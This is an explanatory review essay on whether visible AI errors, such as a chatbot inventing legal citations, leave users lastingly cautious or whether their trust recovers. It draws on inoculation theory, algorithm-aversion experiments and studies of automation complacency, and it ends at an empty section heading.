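# Do visible AI failures make users lastingly more careful, or does the effect fade?

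## What inoculation means and what a failure would have to teach

In June 2023 a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing six cases that a chatbot had invented. Such errors are called hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported outputs from a language model, the type of system behind chatbots. An AI error is a visible failure when the user recognizes it as an error, either first-hand or through a report. The question is whether people who have seen such failures become more careful with AI, and whether they stay careful.

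A small dose of bad AI output now might protect people against worse output later, much as a vaccine protects against disease. Psychologists have studied a similar process since around 1960. In what they call inoculation, a warning plus a weakened, refuted example of some influence builds resistance to that influence later. Whether AI failures work this way depends on what inoculation requires and on what "careful" means.

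### Doubting, checking and using

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behavior of letting a system's output affect what one decides or does. Verification means checking an output against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is an action, not a feeling. One of their examples is the 2023 brief, where the lawyers filed what the chatbot gave them, whatever they thought of it.

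Lower trust often doesn't lead to more checking or less reliance. A tenant with ten minutes before a call with the landlord might ask a chatbot how much notice the law requires, half suspect that the answer is wrong, and use it anyway because there is no time to find the statute. Ibrahim and colleagues write that trust guides the intention to rely, but the wish to save time or effort also affects what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted AI advice despite their reservations about the system. Having an easy answer available can also reduce checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked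 facts significantly less and performed worse.

People can check an AI's answer and still miss the mistake. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) therefore separates attempted from successful verification, and both from skepticism, the recognition that an answer may need checking. A skeptical user may search, find a page that repeats the mistake, and come away reassured. Another may reject an answer without finding anything wrong with it. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly, so researchers often infer doubt from a change in behavior. After a visible failure, a drop in trust is weak evidence about how people behave, and a drop in reliance doesn't show whether they checked more answers or simply dismissed more.

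### McGuire's vaccine

William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, studied beliefs that almost everyone holds and almost nobody has had to defend, such as the belief that one should see a doctor once a year. He called them cultural truisms. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) compares a person who holds such a belief to someone raised in a germ-free environment, because the person is confident but highly vulnerable to the first serious attack. By the same analogy, a person exposed to a weakened form of the attack will develop defenses against it.

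The vaccine was a text of about 600 words. It began by stating that the belief was obviously true, but that misguided attacks on it did occur and it would be wise to know their fallacies. It then presented two counterarguments (for example, that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization among doctors) and refuted each in detail.

Later researchers named the parts of an inoculation. Forewarning tells people that a challenge is coming. It is meant to produce threat, which in the theory means recognizing that one's own position is vulnerable. The weakened attack and its refutation follow. Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016), in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, give the example of a message to teenagers who already dislike smoking. It warns them that friends will press them to change their minds, raises the claim that smoking isn't really bad for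 you, and answers it. The standard form of the theory requires people to hold the attitude before they are inoculated. Researchers have since relaxed this requirement, and Compton and van der Linden (2026), in *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, describe recent work on inoculating people who do not yet hold the desired position. They also suggest that people need enough threat to start defending themselves, but that more threat beyond that point does not necessarily produce more resistance.

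McGuire tested the idea on 168 students, who rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. The average rating was 12.44 with no attack and no defense, and 9.94 after an attack alone. Students who had first read a refutation of the arguments used in the attack averaged 12.16 afterward, which is nearly full protection. But when the attack used new arguments, the average was 9.96, about the same as with no refutation.

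That last figure comes from a single session, with the attack right after the defense. Two earlier studies left two days or a week between defense and attack, and did find protection against new arguments. McGuire guessed that people need time to collect their own reasons once something has shaken their confidence, and that their motivation to do so later decays. A later meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many experiments), which Compton and colleagues cite, also found that protection can extend to arguments the message never mentioned, though the single-session result shows that it doesn't always.

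In McGuire's experiment, a text that gave only reasons in favor of the belief raised it to 13.48, the highest score of any treatment, but after an attack it fell to about 10.5. How strongly people held the belief just after a treatment was a poor guide to how well it withstood an attack. For the same reason, opinion polls from the week of a chatbot scandal may be a poor guide to how careful users will be later.

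The basic finding held when Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated McGuire's first experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities. They attacked the students' beliefs two to seven days after the defense. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students and by 2.22 among those who had received no treatment. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Here it is 0.82 points divided by about 2, or about 0.4, which means the average inoculated student resisted the attack better than roughly two thirds of the untreated ones. The effect was clear for a belief about investing in education, but for a belief about antibiotics the inoculated and untreated students did not differ significantly.

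Two distinctions from later research matter for AI. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) separate passive inoculation, in which people receive a ready-made refutation, from active inoculation, in which they produce their own, often in a game or quiz. Both kinds work. They also separate inoculation against a single claim from inoculation against a technique. For example, a true headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination implies that the vaccination caused the death, when one event merely followed the other. Learning that this story is misleading prepares readers only for this story, whereas learning to notice the technique helps them with other headlines too. Most prebunking, which means inoculating people against misinformation before they encounter it, now targets techniques.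 Fransen and colleagues regard this as a different process from McGuire's, because it trains people to recognize manipulation rather than strengthening their beliefs about the topic.

### A scandal as a vaccine

For a publicized AI failure, the attitude to be protected would be something like "a fluent answer may be wrong, so check it when it matters." Some users already hold that attitude. Others have never thought about it, so the failure would have to create the attitude before anything could protect it.

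The 2023 story contains a warning, but readers may not apply it to themselves. In inoculation theory, threat means recognizing one's own vulnerability, and a reader can easily decide that the lawyers were careless and that a sensible person would have noticed.

A publicized AI error is like the weakened dose in an inoculation, because readers already know it is wrong when they see it and it can do them no harm. It may also be too weak, because practice on absurd errors prepares readers poorly for plausible ones. Errors that make the news are often absurd once somebody has pointed them out, whereas hallucinated answers can be as fluent and confident as correct ones, as Blanchard and colleagues note.

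The comparison fails mostly at the refutation. News coverage of the brief established that six particular cases did not exist, but hardly anyone will meet those cases again. The next error will concern something else, such as a medicine or a tax deadline, so the user is in roughly the same position as McGuire's students when the attack used new arguments. Readers could learn one method from the story, looking up every case before citing it, but that method covers little beyond legal citations. Technique-based inoculation is also harder to design for hallucinations than for propaganda, because people can learn to spot the trick in a manipulative headline, while an invented fact in a chatbot's answer may show no sign of being false.

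The nearest substitute is probably knowledge of where a system tends to fail. In the review by Blanchard and colleagues, general warnings that AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of a system's typical failures improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains. The evidence for such targeted information is still thin, but it suggests that this information is what a typical scandal lacks. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* notes that people also use "prebunking" for warnings and labels that do not meet the core criteria of inoculation. Publicized failures mostly belong in that group.

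In theory, a failure that users catch themselves looks more promising. They refuted the AI's answer, which brings the experience closer to active inoculation, and found a way of checking that worked at least once. Users get these benefits only if they notice the error.

### Discernment and blanket distrust

Even if a failure changes users' behavior, the change can be the wrong one. Suppose three people use a chatbot that gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. The first accepts every answer. The second has read about a scandal and now rejects 30% of all answers without being able to tell which are wrong. The third has learned something about where the errors are.

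| User | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Blanket distrust | 63 | 27 | 7 | 3 |
| Discerning | 87 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Blanket distrust means accepting fewer outputs overall, whether correct or wrong. It reduces the number of accepted errors from 10 to 7, but the user also rejects 27 correct answers. Of the 70 answers this user still accepts, 7 are wrong, the same 10% error rate as for the user who accepts everything. Discernment means accepting correct outputs while rejecting wrong ones. The discerning user rejects only 10 answers in all, and about 3% of the accepted ones are wrong. Worthwhile lasting protection means that users become more discerning and stay that way.

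Rejecting answers is also different from checking them. The distrustful user could look up those 30 answers in a reliable source instead of discarding them. That would take time, but the user would keep the 27 good answers and still reject the 3 bad ones.

Real people fall somewhere between these types. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled over 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgment, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. That difference shows some discernment, but not much, and people mostly kept their first judgment. Chatbot users often have no first judgment, so in ordinary use they probably resist wrong answers less than these figures suggest.

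Misinformation researchers have been arguing over the same distinction between sensitivity (the ability to tell true from false) and response bias (a general tendency to answer "true" or "false"). *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found that an online game teaching the tactics of fake news made players more likely to call any tweet false, with little if any gain in sensitivity. A reanalysis of five earlier experiments had found the same pattern. More recently, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos do improve sensitivity. They also found no general shift toward distrust, which Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. The meta-analysis should carry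 more weight because it draws on more data. Still, it covers games and videos designed to teach a skill, so its results may not apply to a chatbot scandal, which isn't designed to teach anything.

A visible failure also gives users no practice at spotting errors. According to van der Linden and colleagues, feedback on performance can counteract unwanted skepticism and promote better discernment. Chatbot users would need ground-truth feedback, which tells them the correct answer after they have made a decision. They seldom get it, because a wrong answer looks just like a right one unless someone checks it.

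There are three views of what happens after a visible failure. The most hopeful is that a vivid error makes users lastingly more careful, much as a vaccine leaves immunity. The second is that users become more careful at first, but their caution fades as correct answers accumulate. The third is that small failures users have been led to expect teach them to tolerate later ones, so the inoculation protects their trust in the chatbot instead of making them more careful.

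## The view that failures leave lasting caution

A failure leaves lasting caution only if people rely less on the system afterward and continue to do so through the many correct answers that follow. Evidence that people rely less on a system after it fails dates from well before chatbots, but there is less evidence that the change lasts. The best of that evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted failures on purpose.

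### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Their five studies had 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted, as a percentile, how well each had done relative to classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

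One group first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the correct answer after each. A second group made 15 predictions themselves and also saw the answers. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Before judging ten new applicants, everyone chose whether the model's predictions or their own would count for all ten. Each of those predictions could earn them a dollar if it came within five percentiles of the truth.

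The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Even so, people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of those who watched both forecasters, 83% saw the model outperform the human, and they too tended to bet on it less. Watching a human make larger errors did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

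Some of this caution was justified, because watching the model made people's estimates of its accuracy more realistic. In the first study, the control group guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time, while people who had watched only the model guessed 28%. The bonuses it would have earned imply a true rate of about 18%. The bets are harder to justify. People who had watched both forecasters still expected the model to hit the target more often than they themselves would, 37% of the time against 32%, yet across the studies, people who had watched the model mostly bet on the human. Seeing a machine err seems to put people off it more than their own estimates of its accuracy would explain.

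One possible reason is that people expect machines to be flawless. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe earlier work on this "perfect automation schema." People who thought in all-or-nothing terms, for example agreeing that an automated system that makes an error is broken, lost more trust after an error. High expectations alone did not predict the loss. If this explanation is right, the reaction should be weaker among people who already expect chatbots to make mistakes, as many users now do.

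Unrealistic expectations were common in 2015. In the largest study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it got only 6 right. These expectations do not fully explain why people were less willing to bet on the model after watching it perform. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 55% of those who had watched it bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

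Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues also thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which may be why they forgave human errors more easily. With chatbots, the same reasoning could make lasting caution less likely. Companies regularly release new versions, so a user who remembers a failure can assume that the company has since fixed it.

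Later work narrowed the finding. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argued in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and that the older evidence for a general mistrust of algorithms is mixed. This is compatible with the 2015 results, where the control groups also had more confidence in the model than in the human forecaster, and the aversion came from seeing errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) then found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can edit an answer or ask again, so they have less reason to abandon the system. The decisions pooled by Berger and colleagues showed that people still prefer their own judgment with newer systems, though that may have little to do with earlier errors.

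### A few confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study AI errors that resemble confident hallucinations more than a forecast that misses by 20 percentiles does. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI and a percentage showing how confident the AI was. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgment, and then learned the truth. The size of the bet measured how much they trusted the confidence figure.

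Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was generally higher when it was right than when it was wrong. A control group saw only these normal answers. Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal answers. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. Right answers given with low confidence lowered bets much less.

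The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. The table shows average bets, the share of correct judgments about the AI, and average earnings from the 19th question on.

| Confident errors | Bet up to question 40 | Bet after question 40 | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
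| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

A single confident error did not significantly lower participants' bets, but three or more did. The bets stayed almost as low after question 40, when participants had seen more than 20 normal answers in a row. This supports the hopeful view that failures leave lasting caution.

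However, the lasting effect of the errors was mostly hesitation. People's ability to judge the AI partly recovered after five or more errors, but on average it never exceeded that of the control group, who had seen no confident errors and also earned the most. Timid bets might have paid off if the AI had made more confident errors later, but it made none, so the game could not show whether caution protected people.

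The distrust also spread across subjects. In a further experiment, the AI answered math and trivia questions but made its confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents in the other. People learned something about where the AI failed, but more than half of the drop carried over to the subject in which it had performed normally.

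Participants in these games had ten normal answers before anything went wrong, and errors may matter more when they come first. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (Nourani et al., 2021) tested the effect of order by having people check whether cooks were following kitchen rules, using a tool that recognizes activities in cooking videos. Some people began with tasks the tool did well, and others began with its weak spots. Those who saw the weak spots first relied more on themselves and made fewer mistakes, but they also underestimated the tool. Those who saw its strengths first made significantly more errors by following it. A failure in someone's first week with a chatbot may therefore make them more careful than a publicized failure would after years of satisfactory use.

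### Why people who quit stay away

A bad impression can also last because it stops people from collecting the evidence that would correct it. In 2001 the organization theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that once a cat has sat on a hot stove lid, it will never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one. Their simulations showed that learners who repeat whatever has gone well come to avoid risky or unfamiliar options, even good ones.

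Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and each of them checks its first five answers. Anyone who finds two or more errors quits for good. By chance alone, about 81 people will quit after seeing the chatbot get at most 60% of its answers right. About 590 others will find no errors and think the chatbot is better than it is. If they keep using it and checking its answers, they will eventually find errors and correct their view, but the 81 who quit will see no more answers that could correct theirs.

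This could explain why some people stay cautious for years, but none of the AI experiments described so far tested it. In the betting game, participants learned whether each answer was correct no matter how little they bet, so something else kept their bets low. In the forecasting studies, participants chose only once.

The hot stove effect also keeps people cautious only if they stop using chatbots. Someone who keeps using one and checks every answer will mostly find that the answer was right, which may make them less cautious over time. Avoiding AI is also harder than it was, because AI answers now appear in search results and colleagues' documents. People who have stopped using chatbots will therefore still see some of their output, including correct answers.

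### Training with planted failures

Pilots and plant operators usually can't stop using automation. Their trainers want them to keep using it and keep checking it, as a careful chatbot user would. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether automation failures during training would produce this habit. They used a simulation called AutoCAMS, in which the participant supervises a spacecraft's life support system. When a part such as a valve breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm and offers a diagnosis. The participant can accept the diagnosis at once or first check it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

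Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. They told all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail and to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it gave no output during two of the ten faults, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they knew.

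In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The students who had experienced missed alarms had also checked the system more often while no alarm was on, about 19 times a minute against 14. With roughly ten people in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is large.

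The result matters for publicized chatbot failures because the students who received only the warning were in much the same position as a newspaper reader. They knew that the system could fail and that they ought to check it. That knowledge did little for them until they experienced a failure themselves. When the aid missed another fault soon afterward, only 22% of them failed to respond, close to the 18% in the group that had received special training.

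This caution did not carry over to a different kind of failure, though. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the last fault, 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups, even though all of them had already worked through at least two missed alarms. In an earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no problem. The researchers concluded that training has to include a failure of every function that might fail. That is feasible for an aid with two functions, but much harder for a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

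Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied how long the caution lasts. They warned 88 engineering students that their diagnostic aid was not perfect. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, and then a wrong one at the end.

In the two-hour sessions, the early failure sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking did not decline as trust returned. Throughout the two hours, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference is small, partly because trained and forewarned students were already checking nearly everything. Still, this is the best evidence that failures leave lasting caution, because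 students kept verifying diagnoses after the distrust that presumably led them to do so had faded. A survey of trust taken after two hours would have missed this effect.

The evidence that the habit protected anyone for two hours is weaker. At the end, 2 of the 44 students with an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 without one. Most of that difference came from the half-hour sessions, where the counts were 0 of 22 and 6 of 22. After two hours, they were 2 of 22 and 3 of 22. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of session length, but the numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasted or faded.

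Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 5 had looked at everything they needed to reject it, but 4 of those 5 could not correctly recall what they had seen. They had kept checking but had stopped paying attention to the results.

In both Berlin experiments, people took the final test within hours of the planted failures. In a later experiment with a similar simulation, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and came back a week later for a three-hour test. Their training had created differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test. People who had trained with missed alarms were also very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, so the lesson again did not carry over to a different kind of failure.

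The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, meaning too little monitoring of automation, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following faulty aids. The Berlin results are slightly less discouraging. Planted failures reduced errors but did not eliminate them, at least for a few hours and for the kind of failure people had experienced.

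### How chatbot use differs

In all of these experiments, participants could find out when the system was wrong. The forecasting studies and the betting game showed the correct answer after every prediction or question. In AutoCAMS, the alarm stayed red if the participant ordered the wrong repair. A chatbot gives no such signal, so the experiments can only show how people respond to errors they know about.

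The participants also saw far more errors than most chatbot users do. The admissions model missed by about 23 percentiles on average, so people who watched it for 15 rounds saw repeated misses. The AI in the betting game gave wrong answers 30% of the time in normal operation, and the Berlin aid missed two of the ten faults in training. Today's chatbots answer most everyday questions correctly, so users are reminded less often that chatbots can fail. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that in aviation and similar fields, people who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much. Chatbots are far less reliable than that, but each improvement makes failures rarer. A rare failure may shock users more, but they then have longer to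 forget it before the next one.

Attention is another difference. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment where people missed many more failures of an automated monitoring system while doing two other tasks. The problem disappeared when supervising the system was their only task. Participants in the forecasting studies and the betting game had nothing else to do, whereas people often turn to a chatbot because they are busy with something else.

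Finally, an effect described as "lasting" in a laboratory may have been tracked for only a few minutes. The betting game took 6.7 minutes on average, so the 45 normal answers that failed to restore people's bets took only about five minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a source in March and next needs a source in June has to remember the failure for three months, with many correct answers in between.

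## The view that caution fades as good experience accumulates

Someone who keeps using a chatbot after a failure will mostly get correct answers. Each one is a little evidence that the failure was unusual, so it is sensible for the user to become less cautious. On this view, caution fades because later experience outweighs the failure, even in users who don't forget it the way people forget inoculation messages.

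### A counting model

Suppose a user judges a chatbot by the share of its answers that have been good, and so far 18 have been good and 2 bad. Then the chatbot invents a source, the user passes it on to a client, and the client notices. The user gives this failure as much weight as five ordinary bad answers. Both that weight and the idea that people keep a tally are assumptions made for illustration.

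| Stage | Good answers | Bad answers, as weighted | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Just after the failure | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| After 45 more good answers | 63 | 7 | 90% |
| If the user quits after the failure | 18 | 7 | 72% |

If the failure had counted as one bad answer, the estimate would have fallen only to 86%, so most of the drop comes from how vivid the failure was. At 90% reliability, nine good answers offset one bad one, so a failure that counts as five bad answers takes 45 good ones to offset, and one that counts as ten takes 90. The estimate of the user who quits stays at 72%, which is the hot stove effect again.

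A run of 45 good answers should raise suspicion, because a chatbot that is right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of producing one. A user whose estimate recovers that fast either has a better chatbot than before or has missed some of its errors. If the chatbot stayed at 90% and the user noticed every error, the estimate would take about 425 more answers to climb back to 89%. In this model, caution fades fastest in the users who are worst at spotting errors.

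Limited memory can make caution fade even faster. A user who judges an AI only by its last 20 answers will no longer count the failure after 20 good ones. The user's estimate of the AI's reliability is then 100%, higher than before the failure.

### Rare errors and lucky escapes

People seem to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues offered gambles to people who either read the odds or had to discover them by clicking buttons and watching the outcomes. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. About two thirds of those who read the odds took the certain loss, but fewer than a third of those who learned from experience did.

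Part of the reason is that the second group drew small samples, in which a rare event often doesn't appear. People also gave more weight to recent outcomes. If a chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong, two thirds of users will likewise see no error in their first 20 answers, even if they check every one.

People who read about a rare event tend to make the opposite mistake and give it too much weight. News coverage of a chatbot failure is only loosely like a gamble with stated odds, since reporters rarely say how often such failures happen. Still, the contrast suggests how the same person could overreact to a scandal in the first week and underreact a few months later, after a lot of ordinary use.

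People may not count an error as an error if it does no harm. In experiments published in 2008, the decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied near-misses, in which only luck prevents a disaster. People rated managers whose projects had narrowly escaped failure much more favorably than managers who had made the same decisions but whose projects had failed. People who knew about earlier near-misses were also more willing to take the risky option themselves. They treated the escape as evidence that the risk was small.

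Chatbot users often act on a wrong answer without coming to harm. For example, someone asks whether two medicines are safe to combine, gets a wrong "yes," takes both, and feels fine. They can't tell from that experience that the answer was wrong, so they count it as a success.

### How trust comes back after an error

The model predicts that people will return to a system that errs once and then performs well. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) tested this in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* with 87 people who played the manager of a flood protection organization. In each of ten rounds, they predicted a river's water level, saw an advisor's forecast, and could then revise their prediction. Some believed the advisor was an algorithm and others believed it was a human expert, but the forecasts were identical. The first forecast was badly wrong, and following it cost players 30% of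 their starting money, but the other nine forecasts were good.

On average, people moved 0.36 of the way from their own prediction toward the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. Between the second round and the last, use of the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than use of the expert's. This fits the view that caution fades, but the evidence is weak. The result reached statistical significance only after the researchers adjusted for people's initial expectations. Everyone also saw the bad forecast, so the rise could reflect growing ease with any new tool rather than recovery from the error.

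A much larger study supports the mechanism more directly. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would go on a second date. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some learned the actual outcome after each couple. In this group, people who followed the AI's advice on one couple tended to follow it more on the next, but they relied on it less if it had made their prediction worse. Neither pattern appeared among people who never learned the outcomes.

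People raise or lower their trust after each result when they can see the results. Chatbot users seldom can, so if their trust grows anyway, it must be based on weaker evidence, such as answers that sounded right or caused no trouble.

Trust came back more slowly in an experiment with a language model. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third. Trust fell immediately, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The counting model produces a similar curve, because each new answer matters less as the total grows. But participants' ratings of how reliable each answer was recovered far sooner than their trust in the system, and some of their comments expressed lasting distrust despite the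 later accuracy. Apparently, people could recognize that the current answer was fine and still distrust the model because of the earlier error.

### Early and late errors

In the counting model, an error matters less to someone who has already seen many good answers. A user who has seen 180 good and 20 bad answers also starts at 90%, but the same vivid failure lowers the estimate only to 88%, compared with 72% for the user with a shorter record. Early errors should therefore lower the estimate more than late ones.

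Two studies found that an algorithm's early errors reduce reliance on it more than late errors do, but their results differ on whether the reduction lasts. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases, each before and after advice from an algorithm. Trust fell after both early and late errors and quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too. In *When Algorithms Err* (2023), which describes two experiments with a predictive algorithm, the reduction after early errors persisted, while the smaller drop after a late error was temporary.

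The second study also found that timing no longer made a significant difference when users had more control over how to use the predictions. Chatbot users have that kind of control, so an early failure may affect them less than it affects people who can only accept or reject a forecast.

A third experiment seems to contradict both. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch an AI sort 14 images, either for military security or for social media moderation. Most participants saw one error, either serious or minor, which came first, last or at a random point. Trust was lowest when a serious error came last, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. The differences were significant mainly in the military setting.

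The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, after the final image. People who saw the error first saw 13 correct classifications afterward, which gave them time to regain trust, while people who saw it last had none. One participant described such a recovery, from "bad AI tool" to "surprisingly really good AI tool." The experiment shows that a recent error lowers trust more than an old one, as we would expect if caution fades. It can't show whether an early or a late error lowers trust more once the same number of correct answers has followed it.

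In the betting game of Dhuliawala and colleagues, bets stayed low, which fits less well with the view that caution fades. But the AI in that game made several confident errors in a row and was often wrong afterward too, so users' experience after the failure wasn't very good. In the legal cases, an advisor that otherwise performed well made isolated errors, which is closer to what users of a current chatbot see.

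A more serious problem for this view is that the students tested by Reichenbach and colleagues kept checking after their trust had returned. They had learned a procedure for checking. The participants judging legal cases had no such procedure, and their reliance returned along with their trust. Most chatbot users resemble those participants, though someone whose job includes a fixed checking routine may resemble the students.

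### Recovery without improvement

Trust sometimes returns even though the system keeps failing. In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) had ten younger adults try two assistive robots, one that wiped shaving cream off their leg and one that fed them with a spoon. Each robot completed three trials without a mistake, then made three planned errors over the next six trials. Trust in the bathing robot fell when the errors began but had almost returned to its starting level by the end, even though the errors continued. Trust in the feeding robot, which could spill food on people or fling it at them, fell and stayed down.

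Good experience can't explain the rebound, because a robot that fails in half its trials should keep losing trust. The researchers suggest that people may have seen the bathing errors as less severe, and they could have learned over the session that a missed patch of shaving cream does no harm. With ten participants, the rebound could also be chance. Nine older adults who tried only the feeding robot showed no significant change in trust, and just four of them mentioned seeing an error.

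In a larger robot study, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure, then changed little after the next two. The puzzles without failures in between may have roughly offset the effect of the new failures on trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite an experiment in which trust in a robot grew over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same.

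Outside the laboratory, people often stop using a voice assistant for a task it got wrong, regain confidence by having it do simple things such as playing music, and resume the original task after a short time. This finding comes from *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023), which drew on interviews with 12 users, 199 failures collected from 107 users, and a survey.

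The counting model doesn't account for which tasks the good experiences involved. Playing a hundred songs correctly is little evidence that an assistant will send a message to the right person. Someone who caught a chatbot inventing a court case may use it for recipes and polite emails, find nothing wrong, and then trust it with another legal question, even though none of that good experience involved legal questions.

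The logistics planners in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) had worked with an AI planning system for several years, longer than the users in any of the other studies. They could clearly point out the system's imperfections but had come to trust it anyway. According to Tabatabaei and colleagues, the planners had learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small adjustments. This is a healthier way for caution to fade, because knowing where the system went wrong seems to have let them stop worrying about it in general. Inconsistency disrupted their trust. For example, frequent attempts to improve the system made it harder to understand. Chatbots also change often, so their users may have trouble building up the same kind of knowledge.

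### Better AI and less attention

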